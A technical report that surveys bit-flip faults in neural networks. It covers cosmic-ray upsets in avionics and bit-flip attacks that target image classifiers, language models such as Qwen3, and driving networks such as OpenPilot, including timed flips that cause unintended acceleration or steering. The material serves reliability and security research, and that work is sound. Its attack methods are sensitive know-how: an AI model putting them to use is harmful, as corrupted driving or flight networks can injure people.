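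Airbus seems to have identified radiation as the cause by elimination. According to SIDC, Airbus engineers tried different scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except a single-event upset. This method is only as good as the list of scenarios. Airbus had released no further information by May 2026 (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*), so outsiders cannot check the list.

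Airbus's public statement blamed "intense solar radiation", according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*, but this fits poorly with the space weather on the day of the incident. SIDC notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress in late October and considers a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system a more likely cause. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so one could have struck the aircraft even in quiet conditions. A powerful solar storm did occur on 11 November, 12 days after the incident.

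The NTSB's preliminary findings, published in January 2026, are more cautious than Airbus's statement. They say that Airbus identified the ELAC's software design as "a possible contributing factor", and they don't mention radiation. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, relays information from the US authorities that the pitch-down probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs.

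Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELAC, and the switchover is central to their case. Their complaint alleges that JetBlue knew switchovers had repeatedly caused sudden pitch changes across its fleet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Their lawyers also argue that the French investigators did not list radiation as a likely cause. That argument is weak because the French notice describes when the aircraft pitched down but gives no cause for the switchover.

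Radiation and a switchover could both have played a part. A particle might have corrupted data that came into use when one computer took over from the other, or the corruption might have triggered the switchover. A software fault might also have made the aircraft pitch down during a switchover without any radiation. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which of these happened, and Daniels reported in May 2026 that the US investigation was still open. Thompson (2026), in *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule*, writes that the emergency was "traced back" to a vulnerability to solar radiation, which is a stronger claim than the investigators have made.

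If Airbus is right, a software update made existing hardware more vulnerable to radiation. Daniels, a software safety engineer, explains that this can happen when new software lacks precautions against corrupted data. When he worked on the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, but he calls this a guess.

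Updating a neural network would cause the same problem. A new version puts different parameters into the same memory, so an error in a bit may be harmless before the update but dangerous afterwards, and an analysis of the old version would not cover the new one.

### Particle flux in the air and on the ground

Cosmic rays are mostly protons. When they hit molecules in the upper atmosphere, they produce a cascade of other particles, including neutrons. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so they pass through air and an aircraft's skin more easily than protons do. They are the main cause of radiation-induced bit flips at the altitudes where airliners fly.

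Flux is the number of particles that pass through one square centimetre in an hour. The ATSB gives these approximate values for high-energy neutrons, taken from an international specification for avionics:

| Location | Neutrons per cm² per hour |
|---|---|
| Earth's surface, moderate latitudes | under 20 |
| 40,000 feet, tropics | under 2,100 |
| 40,000 feet, 45° latitude | 5,600 |
| 40,000 feet, between 60° latitude and the poles | 8,400 |

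An aircraft at 40,000 feet encounters about 300 times as many neutrons as a car at sea level. Latitude has a smaller but still noticeable effect. On Qantas flight 72, over the sea near the Tropic of Capricorn, the estimated flux was only about 1,000.

Solar storms can raise these numbers for hours or days. During the storm of November 2025, balloon-borne sensors at about 40,000 feet measured nearly ten times the normal radiation dose rate. SIDC cites radiation experts who say aircraft memory could have suffered about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. The February 1956 storm was much stronger. Thompson describes a University of Surrey study which found that an extreme storm could raise the number of upsets in an aircraft's electronics from a handful an hour to thousands. A proof that a network tolerates any two bit flips would offer little protection during such a storm.

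### How a neutron-beam test works

Airline service records cannot provide a reliable rate of bit flips, because most flips leave no record. Error-correcting memory usually repairs them without logging anything useful. When a flip causes a fault, restarting the computer clears it, so mechanics find nothing wrong and return the unit to service. In Qantas's A330 fleet, the ATSB found 116 other fault events involving air data units in 312,834 flight hours between 2003 and 2008. Engineers removed the unit for examination after only 24, and the manufacturer attributed two to single-event upsets. For most of the rest, the ATSB lacked the information to determine a cause.

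Engineers therefore put the electronics in a particle beam, which compresses years of exposure into minutes. They count the errors and divide by the fluence, the total number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre during the test:

$$\sigma=\frac{\text{number of errors}}{\text{fluence}}$$

The result, $\sigma$, is the area of an imaginary target that would produce the observed number of errors if every neutron that hit it caused one. Multiplying $\sigma$ by the neutron flux at a given altitude gives the expected number of errors per hour there.

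The manufacturer of the Qantas unit ran such a test in 2005, while investigating a different fault. The beam corrupted the software of an older-type unit, which had no error correction, after about a minute. From this, the engineers calculated a mean time between failures of about 30,300 hours. A unit with a newer processor module, which had error correction, usually failed by shutting down, and its mean time between failures was only about 6,200 hours.

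The test had too few runs to show that error correction made the unit worse. The older type had only one run, with a failure at 30,300 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true mean time to failure of anywhere from about 8,000 hours to more than a million. The newer type had four runs, so its average is also uncertain. The test does show that error-correcting memory does not prevent every failure. One reason, according to Daniels, is that it does not cover bit flips in the processor's registers or cache.

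(The ATSB describes the beam as delivering billions of neutrons per square centimetre per second. If one minute represented 30,300 hours at 5,600 neutrons an hour, the actual figure would be about three million. The larger number may be the total output of the neutron source.)

A test of an object detector, a network that finds cars and pedestrians in images, follows the same steps. Engineers run the network on a set of images with the beam off and record the correct output. They then run the same images repeatedly with the beam on, while a computer outside the beam compares each output with the record. Some errors only move the box around a pedestrian by a pixel, but others make the network miss the pedestrian or detect one who isn't there. Engineers divide the number of these more serious errors by the total observed to get the share that matters for safety.

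A corrupted weight persists from image to image during a radiation test, so engineers who only count wrong images might record one particle strike as thousands of errors. To avoid this, they have to compare the stored weights with a clean copy after each error and then reload them. If the beam covers only the graphics processor, the main memory beside it receives few neutrons, and engineers learn little about the parameters stored there.

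Test results also depend on the beam's energy. The 2005 test used neutrons of 14 million electronvolts, near the bottom of the high-energy range. Neutrons in the atmosphere can have much more energy, which makes them more likely to flip several bits at once. Chips with the same part number can also differ in sensitivity. An expert told the ATSB that the difference could be a factor of two or three within a batch, and up to ten between batches.

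### From flux to harmful errors

For a network in memory without ECC, the expected number of harmful flips per hour is

$$R=\varphi\,\sigma_{\text{bit}}\,N\,c$$

where $\varphi$ is the neutron flux, $\sigma_{\text{bit}}$ the sensitive area of one bit, $N$ the number of bits and $c$ the share of bits whose corruption would be dangerous.

Suppose a network the size of Supercombo, the OpenPilot driving network, runs on an aircraft at 40,000 feet, where the flux is 5,600 particles per cm² per hour. Its convolution weights occupy 185,971,712 bits. The ATSB scaled results from 1990s studies to 544 kilobytes of memory, the amount in the Qantas unit, and obtained between 0.0001 and 0.01 upsets per flight hour. Since 544 kilobytes is about 4.5 million bits, each bit flips between $2.2\times10^{-11}$ and $2.2\times10^{-9}$ times an hour. Dividing by the flux gives a sensitive area of $4\times10^{-15}$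 to $4\times10^{-13}$ cm² per bit, assuming the studies involved a flux close to 5,600.

Before considering which bits are dangerous, the number of flips per hour is therefore

$$5{,}600\times(4\times10^{-15}\ \text{to}\ 4\times10^{-13})\times1.86\times10^{8}\approx0.0042\ \text{to}\ 0.42$$

This is one flip every 240 hours at the low end and one every 2.4 hours at the high end.

These are old memory chips, but the result can be checked against the more recent estimate of 60 errors per hour per gigabyte during the storm of November 2025. If errors rise in proportion to radiation dose, the normal rate would be about a tenth of that, or six per hour per gigabyte. A network of 186 million bits would then suffer about 0.14 flips an hour, which is within the range. This is only a rough check, because dose is not the same as neutron flux and the estimate may not apply to the kind of memory in a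 particular computer. Main memory in a modern car could be much less sensitive. Helmut Puchner of Infineon considers DRAM cells relatively stable.

The share of dangerous bits, $c$, is harder to estimate because it depends on the network, the storage format and the definition of harm. A pessimistic assumption is that one bit in 32 is dangerous, since flipping one particular exponent bit makes nearly any 32-bit floating-point weight enormous. This probably overstates the danger, because a later layer may cancel the effect. An optimistic assumption is one bit in a million, the figure used for illustration in the previous section.

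ECC corrects single flips, so most of the remaining errors occur when one particle flips several bits. The ATSB estimates that this happens in about 1% of events. If all of these events affected two bits in the same memory word, ECC would reduce the number of harmful events by a factor of 100. The reduction could be greater, because designers can place the bits of a word far apart on the chip and the usual ECC at least detects a double flip. It could also be smaller, because denser chips can be more prone to multiple flips. The table uses the factor of 100.

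| Harmful flips per hour | 40,000 feet | Sea level |
|---|---|---|
| One bit in 32 dangerous, no ECC | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ to $1.3\times10^{-2}$ | $4.7\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| One bit in 32 dangerous, with ECC | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ to $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | $4.7\times10^{-9}$ to $4.7\times10^{-7}$ |
| One bit in a million dangerous, no ECC | $4.2\times10^{-9}$ to $4.2\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-11}$ to $1.5\times10^{-9}$ |
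| One bit in a million dangerous, with ECC | $4.2\times10^{-11}$ to $4.2\times10^{-9}$ | $1.5\times10^{-13}$ to $1.5\times10^{-11}$ |

Airbus's specification for the Qantas unit allowed fewer than $3\times10^{-5}$ undetected failures per flight hour. On the pessimistic assumption, the network's failure rate would exceed that limit at altitude without ECC and might exceed it even with ECC. On the optimistic assumption, the rate would be well below the limit with no protection.

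The sea-level figures are small for a single car but can add up across a fleet. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, the most pessimistic row would imply up to 47 harmful flips a day across the fleet, and the most optimistic fewer than one in 180 years.

Two separate particles could also strike the same word before anything repairs the first flip. Even at the high end of the range, the chance of this happening anywhere in the network during a ten-hour flight is about four in a million. On the same flight, single particles are expected to cause up to 0.04 multiple flips, roughly 10,000 times more. Estimates of the error rate with ECC therefore depend mainly on how often one particle flips several bits in a word.

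Published estimates of the upset rate for a single type of equipment can differ widely. Chip tests in 1993 implied that the processor memory in the Qantas type of unit would have an upset about every 1,800 hours at 45,000 feet in a polar region. After the accident, the manufacturer calculated one upset in 51,020 hours. But the unknown share of dangerous bits changes the result in the table by a factor of about 31,000, while memory sensitivity and ECC each change it by a factor of 100. Better radiation data would help, but engineers would learn more about the risk by finding out which bits of the network are dangerous.

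### Why flight hours do not reveal the worst bit

Neither service experience nor a beam test is likely to identify a network's most dangerous bits. At 40,000 feet, a particular bit flips about once in 450 million hours at the highest estimated rate and once in 45 billion hours at the lowest. The type of unit on the Qantas aircraft had accumulated 128 million hours when the ATSB reported. If every one of those units had contained the same neural network, its most dangerous bit would probably never have flipped, even at the highest rate.

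Dangerous combinations of bit flips are even less likely to occur by chance. At the high end, two particular bits would both flip through separate strikes on the same ten-hour flight on average once in about two quadrillion flights. A good safety record would be fair evidence that random flips seldom cause accidents, but it would not show whether an attacker could crash the aircraft by flipping those two bits.

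A radiation beam flips bits faster, but it flips them at random. Many of the flips would go unnoticed, and a common failure such as a shutdown can end the test before a rare one occurs, as the aircraft manufacturers feared for the Qantas unit. To find the most harmful flips, researchers have to search the network, using its structure and parameters to predict where they are.

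## Searches for the most damaging bits in image and language networks

A search for the most damaging bits cannot test every combination. ResNet-18, an image network whose weights occupy 93,516,096 bits, has nearly $10^{94}$ different sets of 13 bits. Researchers instead run the network on sample images, compute the gradient (how strongly the loss depends on each stored number), and use it to rank the bits. They then flip a few high-ranking bits one at a time, measure the loss after each flip, keep the most harmful one, and repeat the process on the damaged network.

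One gradient calculation ranks every bit at once and takes about as long as a few runs of the network. If the search then tries one flip in each of about 20 layers every time it chooses a flip, it needs about 260 trials to choose 13 flips. Testing every bit of ResNet-18 individually would take 93 million trials.

The shortcut picks flips one at a time, so it can miss two flips that are harmless separately but ruinous together. If a search finds 13 flips that ruin the network, anyone can repeat them and observe the damage, but a smaller set may exist. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the network is safe.

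### The 2019 bit-flip attack

Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan introduced this kind of search in *Bit-Flip Attack*. Their best-known test used ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The search used 256 pictures, with the undamaged network's answers in place of the correct labels. A median of 13 flips over five runs reduced accuracy from 69.50% to below 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. (The abstract's starting figure of 69.8% is the accuracy before quantization.) As a control, they flipped 100 random bits, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

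The same search needed 11 bit flips each for the larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and 17 for AlexNet, an older network with 489 million bits. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small images, five runs against one 8-bit network needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips. The minimum number of flips needed to ruin the network was the same in every run, so at least four of the runs failed to find it.

### Sign flips chosen without data

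Searches have since become cheaper. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, choose which bits to flip without running the network at all. They flip sign bits, which turns a weight $\theta$ into $-\theta$, a change of $-2\theta$. In a fully trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the rise in loss depends mainly on $H$, which measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes:

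$$\Delta R\approx\tfrac12(-2\theta)^2H=2\theta^2H$$

If $H$ is similar for all the weights in a layer, the largest weights are the most damaging to flip. The attacker can find them by reading the stored numbers, without any images or test questions. A refined version of the attack also runs the network forwards and backwards once on random noise. In both versions, the attacker must be able to read the weights and change the chosen ones.

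With ten flips, 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost more than 60% of their original accuracy. Many networks showed no consistent loss even after 100,000 random sign flips, though 16 lost at least half their accuracy. The refined version removed 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy with one flip, while the 2019 search needed 11 flips to ruin the network.

The storage format in this comparison is unclear. Galil and colleagues describe the networks as 8-bit in the main text, but an appendix gives identical ResNet-50 figures for full-precision networks. The format matters because flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight, as in the earlier example where 0.85 became −0.43, changes it by the same amount whichever weight in the layer it is. The argument for choosing the largest weights therefore fails for 8-bit networks. It is safest to read the results as evidence about floating-point networks.

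The same method worked on networks that locate objects in photographs and on language models. The table gives scores before and after the flips. Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, ranges from 0 to 1.

| Network | Task and measure | Sign flips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Boxes around objects, average precision | 1 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Outlines of objects, average precision | 1 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
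| YOLOv8-seg | Boxes around objects, average precision | 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Mathematics questions, accuracy | 2 | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics questions, accuracy | 4 | 86% | 4% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | Mathematics questions, accuracy | 17 | 94% | 0% |

Two corrupted detectors failed in different ways on the same picture of a dog. Mask R-CNN still outlined the animal accurately but misclassified it, while YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and reported a bird where its tail was. A car might still brake for an obstacle that its network has mislabeled, but not for one that the network has missed.

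The Qwen3-30B result comes from only 50 questions. A score of zero out of 50 is consistent with a true accuracy of up to about 6%, but the corrupted model kept repeating the same sentence, so its true accuracy was probably close to zero. The model sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, and the two flips were in different experts. Damage to a small part of the network was apparently enough to corrupt everything that followed. By contrast, the model still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips.

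The low flip counts also depended on which layers the researchers searched. Two flips ruined Qwen3-30B when the researchers searched only its first five blocks of layers, but it took seven when they searched the whole model. In Qwen3-4B, the version of the search that never runs the network did almost no damage with 30 flips in the first five blocks, but 14 flips across all layers reduced accuracy to zero. An attacker with no test questions could not tell in advance which layers to search.

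### An attack that doesn't need the parameter values

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not require reading the weights. The attacker still has to run a program on the same computer and know the network's structure, including the shape of each table of parameters and the number of bits per entry. The structure of an open-source network such as Supercombo is public. For other networks, an attacker can sometimes infer it by observing the computer's activity while the network runs.

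The attack works because a quantized image network stores most of its weights as 8-bit integers but usually keeps its biases at higher precision, often as 32-bit integers. The program adds each bias to a sum of products of weights and signals. The largest product of two 8-bit integers is $2^{14}$, or 16,384, but flipping the second-highest bit of a 32-bit bias changes the sum by $2^{30}$, which is 65,536 times as large. The program adds the same bias at every position in the image, so the flip pushes that part of the layer's output to its limit for every input.

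In ResNet18, flipping one random bit in the high-precision parameters reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. For a random flip in the 8-bit weights, the median reduction was zero. An attacker who can flip a bit in the high-precision parameters therefore doesn't need to target a particular one.

Abumandour and colleagues tested this on ten networks, first assuming that every intended flip occurs. Six were convolutional networks, of which four classify CIFAR10 pictures, one detects whether a person is in view, and one recognises spoken commands. The other four were language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They counted a run as a success if accuracy fell to what a network would get by always giving the most common answer. Each convolutional network reached that point within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and each language model did so within 64 flips in at least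 81.5%. The median successful run took 14 flips on ResNet50, the convolutional network that was hardest to degrade, and 24 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hardest language model.

On four of the convolutional networks, random choice needed a median of 2 to 4 flips, while the 2019 search needed 6 to 19. Random choice needed fewer only because the 2019 search covers weights but not biases. A search that included biases would presumably need fewer flips than random choice.

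The results of a gradient search also go out of date when the owner retrains the network, because the parameters change. The biases, however, stay in the same format. When the owner kept retraining the six convolutional networks while the attacker flipped up to four bits in each round, four of the networks still failed in every run. Sending out new parameters would not remove this weakness from a car unless the maker also changed how the network stores them.

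These results also help estimate the risk from radiation. The high-precision parameters held between about 0.2% and 9.7% of the bits in the six convolutional networks. If half the flips there were ruinous, as the ResNet18 result suggests, at least one bit in a thousand would be dangerous. The earlier estimates for cosmic rays ranged from one dangerous bit in 32 to one in a million. At one in a thousand, a quantized network with as many bits as Supercombo, running without ECC at 40,000 feet, would have between four and 400 harmful flips in a million hours. The Qantas unit's limit of 30 undetected failures in a million hours lies within that range.

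### What makes some bits critical

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives a general rule for exponent flips like the one in the earlier example of 0.5. Flipping exponent bit $j$ of a floating-point weight, counting from zero, multiplies the weight by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the weight, and flipping the fourth ($j = 3$) changes it by a factor of 256. Shrinking a weight usually does much less harm than enlarging it, since networks can often work with many of their weights at zero.

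Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight made the floating-point version of ResNet-18 fail. Galil and colleagues found that flipping one chosen exponent bit reduced each of the three language models they tested to zero accuracy, and even flipping a random exponent bit left Qwen3-30B with 6% accuracy.

Ten sign flips did clearly more damage than ten exponent flips in six of 11 image networks and clearly less in four, with one tie. This only weakly supports the claim by Galil and colleagues that sign flips are usually worse in vision. Their method may also favour sign flips, because it picks the largest weights, and flipping the top exponent bit makes any weight of 2 or more tiny.

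Sign flips are also more likely to pass a range check. To pass such checks, *SBFA* (2025) searches only flips that keep a weight between the smallest and largest weights in its layer.

Quantization protects weights well against random bit flips but much less against chosen ones. Rakin and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of bits per weight (4, 6 or 8) and the number of flips an attack needed. According to *BitFlipScope* (2025), three flips found by another search reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of the language model LLaMA3-8B from 67.3% to zero. Stutz and colleagues reduced the damage from random flips by keeping every weight within 0.15 of zero during training. With 1% of bits flipped, the average error was 13.18%, compared with 32.05% without the limit.

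Errors in early layers often spread furthest, because every later layer processes them. An image network's first layers contain small filters that detect edges, and flipping the sign of one large weight can stop a filter from working. In ShuffleNetV2, a single sign flip in the first ten layers removed 93.9% of the accuracy, while five in the last ten removed 0.17%. Rakin and colleagues saw the same pattern in VGG16, where 20 bit flips in the first layer reduced CIFAR10 accuracy to 10.06% and 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%.

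Later layers aren't safe, however. Stutz and colleagues ruined a different CIFAR10 network by flipping bits only in its last layer. In ResNets, which also have connections that skip layers, the most damaging flips tend to be spread more evenly. The evidence from language models is less clear. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) name the attention and output layers as the most sensitive, but in their results the lowest accuracy followed flips in the feed-forward layers.

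More flips don't always do more damage. Two sign-bit flips removed 81% of MobileNetV3-Large's accuracy. Adding a third flip in the same filter as the second partly cancelled the second's effect and reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while adding a third in a different filter increased the loss to 94%. Engineers who test only sets of exactly three flips could therefore miss a more damaging set of two.

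A network's size does not reliably predict how fragile it is to bit flips. Galil and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two across five families of image networks. Yan and colleagues report that smaller language models are more fragile, but in the table above, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 fails after fewer sign flips than the 4-billion-parameter one.

### How far the results apply to cars and aircraft

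The detector results are the closest to driving. A driving network also starts by extracting edges and shapes from camera images, and Supercombo does this with convolution layers like those in the networks tested. Its weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, so they have the exponent and sign bits whose flips badly damaged other networks. Such a network probably has critical bits too, but the number of flips needed to ruin ResNet-50 is a poor guide to how many would make a car dangerous.

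Much of the difficulty comes from using accuracy to measure harm, since a missed pedestrian lowers accuracy no more than a confusion between two breeds of dog. Most of the searches also aim for total collapse, which could be easier to handle on the road because a driver or a monitoring program may notice a nonsensical path at once. A believable path half a metre too far to the left might be more dangerous and take fewer flips. Classifiers also hide small errors, because their answer stays the same until another class gets a higher score. Zhao and colleagues note that Supercombo's final layers instead produce distances and speeds directly, with nothing to mask an error from earlier layers.

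Zhao's group therefore changed the search to measure how far flips move Supercombo's predicted path. They first ranked the network's weights by $(gw)^2$, where $w$ is the weight and $g$ the gradient of the error in the predicted path, and kept the top 100. They then flipped bits in those weights one at a time on recorded drives and kept the flip that moved the path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forward for unintended acceleration or sideways for steering. With 32 bits per weight, choosing two flips takes at most 6,400 trials.

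In simulated driving, these flips caused far more hazards than random sign flips in the 20 or 50 top-ranked weights. This suggests that a weight can matter for accuracy even if changing it doesn't easily cause a crash. But the new search could also choose exponent bits, which may account for some of the difference.

Most of these experiments also flipped the bits in software, so they show the effect of the flips but not whether an attacker could make those exact flips in a car's memory. That depends on the hardware.

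Even less of this evidence applies to flight. The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers about the positions and motion of two aircraft instead of an image, so they have no edge filters to break. Biases take up a larger share of the bits in a small network, which could make a quantized version more vulnerable to random flips, but Raghapur and Stamp's small malware detectors lost performance gradually as flips accumulated. For networks as small as ACAS Xu, researchers can sometimes prove that no flip within a given limit changes the answer, which is a stronger result than a search can give.

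## Bit flips in driving software tested in simulation

Accuracy is a poor guide to how dangerous a corrupted driving network is. Learning by Cheating, a research program that drives a simulated car, plans its path as five points on the road ahead. In one test by Schmedding and colleagues, a corrupted version got four of the five points right during a left turn. The program fitted a curve through all five, so the wrong point made the car swing too wide and hit a wall.

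Large errors can also be harmless. If a network misses the car ahead in one frame, the tracking software may still be tracking it, and the network will probably detect it again in the next frame. A wrong output is dangerous only if the planner acts on it at a bad moment and later frames don't correct it in time.

In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) corrupted the weights of YOLOP, a network that finds vehicles, lane lines and drivable road in camera images. Lane-line detection suffered most. Recorded video can't show whether a car would then leave its lane, because the next frame is the same whatever the network does. Closed-loop simulation can test this, because the network's outputs steer the car and so change what the network sees next. Munir lists such tests as future work.

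### DriveFI and the importance of timing

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran closed-loop tests on two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. Their tool, DriveFI, came from the University of Illinois and NVIDIA. It measures a car's safety margin as

$$\delta=d_{\text{safe}}-d_{\text{stop}}$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while $\delta$ is positive. In one example, a car was accelerating at 33.5 metres per second when another changed lanes in front of it, which cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. With the earlier margin of 20 metres, the same error might have done no harm.

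Random errors almost never coincided with such a moment. In 2,400 runs of DriveAV, each with one random error in the graphics processor's calculations, 1.9% of the errors changed a steering, throttle or brake command. None caused a hazard, which Jha's group defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or straying 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. *VAP* (2024) treats crashes as less serious than silent errors because the system can restart the failed process, but a car moving at 33.5 metres per second travels a long way during a short restart.

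Jha and colleagues attribute the lack of hazards to the design of the driving software. The software recalculates its commands many times a second from fresh data, combines readings from several sensors and smooths out sudden changes. Most driving situations also leave some room for error. Still, 2,400 runs without a hazard are compatible with a true hazard rate of up to about one in 800 runs.

To find the rare dangerous cases, DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each quantity in the software affects the others and the car's motion. For every moment in a simulated drive, the model estimates how the margin $\delta$ would change if one output took a wrong value, for example if a detected pedestrian vanished from the record. DriveFI then simulates only the errors that the model predicts will turn $\delta$ from positive to negative. In three Apollo scenarios, it selected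 561 errors, of which 460 caused hazards. Nearly all of these hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

Those 460 errors were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 simulated moments. In one scenario with no vehicle ahead of or behind the car, no single error was critical. Losing the lane markings was often harmless because Apollo tended to follow the vehicle ahead, but it became critical in bends with no vehicle to follow. A simulation without the right traffic would therefore miss critical errors.

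Simulating only the errors that DriveFI selects takes far less time than simulating every candidate. Jha's group compare the four hours DriveFI took to select the errors with the 615 days it would take to simulate all the candidates. The four hours leave out the 54 hours spent simulating the selected errors, but the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios.

Most of the errors that DriveFI injected lasted for one frame. When Jha's group held the throttle at its maximum for 30 frames in a row, about four seconds, one simulated car braked enough to stay safe. In another run with 30 corrupted frames, the car had too little time left to stop. The group assumed that ECC protected the memory and did not corrupt stored weights, but a flipped weight can last far longer than four seconds.

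*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) compared brief and lasting errors in a simple game where a program crosses a grid to reach a goal and avoid traps. Bit flips that affected a single move hardly changed the program's success rate, because later moves made up for the mistake. Flips that stayed in memory did much more damage.

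### Corrupted weights in Learning by Cheating and OpenPilot

Schmedding's group corrupted the weights themselves. They used recorded drives on real roads to rank each network's weights by $(gw)^2$, the estimate of importance that Zhao's group later adopted. Before each run, they flipped two bits in one weight, then had the program drive along a curved road in cloudy weather in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They compared the effects of corrupting 1,000 randomly chosen weights, the 500 most important weights and the 50 most important.

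| Program | Corrupted weight | Follows too closely | Leaves its lane | Collides | Returns control to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | None | – | 0% | 0% | – |
| Learning by Cheating | Random | – | 5.9% | 5.9% | – |
| Learning by Cheating | Top 500 | – | 12% | 12% | – |
| Learning by Cheating | Top 50 | – | 14% | 14% | – |
| OpenPilot | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenPilot | Random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
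| OpenPilot | Top 500 | 3.3% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| OpenPilot | Top 50 | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

(Learning by Cheating had no vehicle ahead of it to follow, and it has no driver.)

Every hazard in Learning by Cheating ended in a collision because the program has no safety checks. OpenPilot warns the driver and gives up control when its checks detect a problem. Schmedding and colleagues count this as successful mitigation, which assumes that the driver is ready to take over. They also write that OpenPilot's checks fail to prevent many accidents, but collisions occurred in at most 0.5% of its runs, so its hazards are better evidence that the checks miss some problems.

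The most common alert meant that the planner could not find any workable steering or speed command. It appeared in 19.8% of runs with random weights but only 4.0% of runs with the top 50. Flips in important weights may therefore be more likely to produce a wrong path that the planner can follow, which is harder for the checks to catch. (For the top 50, the separate figures for each type of alert add up to only 8.3%, well short of the 18.3% in the table, so the rate of handovers is uncertain.)

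In Learning by Cheating, flipping one exponent bit caused the most hazards, followed by flipping three bits of a weight, two bits, and one mantissa bit. The chance of hitting an exponent bit could explain this order. If the positions are random, three flips in a 32-bit weight hit at least one of the eight exponent bits 59% of the time, and two flips do so 44% of the time. Ordinary ECC corrects single flips, including the most harmful ones in this test.

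The researchers also tested Ranger, a protection that records the normal range of a network's intermediate results and clips anything outside it, on four corrupted versions of Learning by Cheating. Ranger cut the collision rate from 100% to zero when the error was in layer 10 or layer 30. The rate stayed at 100% when the error was in layer 37, and fell only from 84.7% to 78.4% when it was in layer 38. Layers 37 and 38 are at the end of the network, so the clipped value almost directly determines the car's path, and a value at the edge of the normal range can still be badly wrong.

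### Chosen bits at chosen moments

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues introduced STAFI, a method that chooses both which bits to flip and when to flip them. It uses the search described in the previous section to find two bits that, when flipped, push OpenPilot's planned path in a particular direction. It then monitors the simulated drive and flips the bits when the car is most vulnerable. For unintended acceleration, this is when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and the gap divided by the car's speed is below a threshold such as 2.5 seconds. For steering, it is when the car is moving fast enough and is already near the edge of its lane.

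Each run in CARLA lasted up to 60 seconds and began with the car travelling at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle. At that speed, 50 metres is a gap of 3.2 seconds, and a gap of 2.5 seconds is about 39 metres. In the four scenarios, the car followed a curve, the vehicle ahead slowed to 20 mph at an intersection, the vehicle ahead stopped for an obstacle, or another vehicle cut in. Zhao's group tested faults that caused acceleration, steering left, steering right, acceleration with steering left, and acceleration with steering right. They ran each of these five types 20 times in each scenario, for a total of 400 runs.

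| Bits flipped | Moment | Follows too closely | Leaves its lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | Chosen | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Random, top 20 weights | Chosen | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Chosen by search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
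| Chosen by search | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Each run ended at the first collision, and 85.5% of runs ended that way when the bits and the timing of the flips were chosen. With random flips, the car was about as safe as with the intact network, with which it left its lane in 1% of runs.

Most of the effect came from the choice of bits. Flipping the chosen bits at random moments produced about three quarters of the increase in following hazards and nine tenths of the increase in lane departures. Also choosing the moment raised forward collisions by three percentage points and side collisions by two. If each row represents 400 runs, chance could explain differences that small, though probably not the larger rise in hazards.

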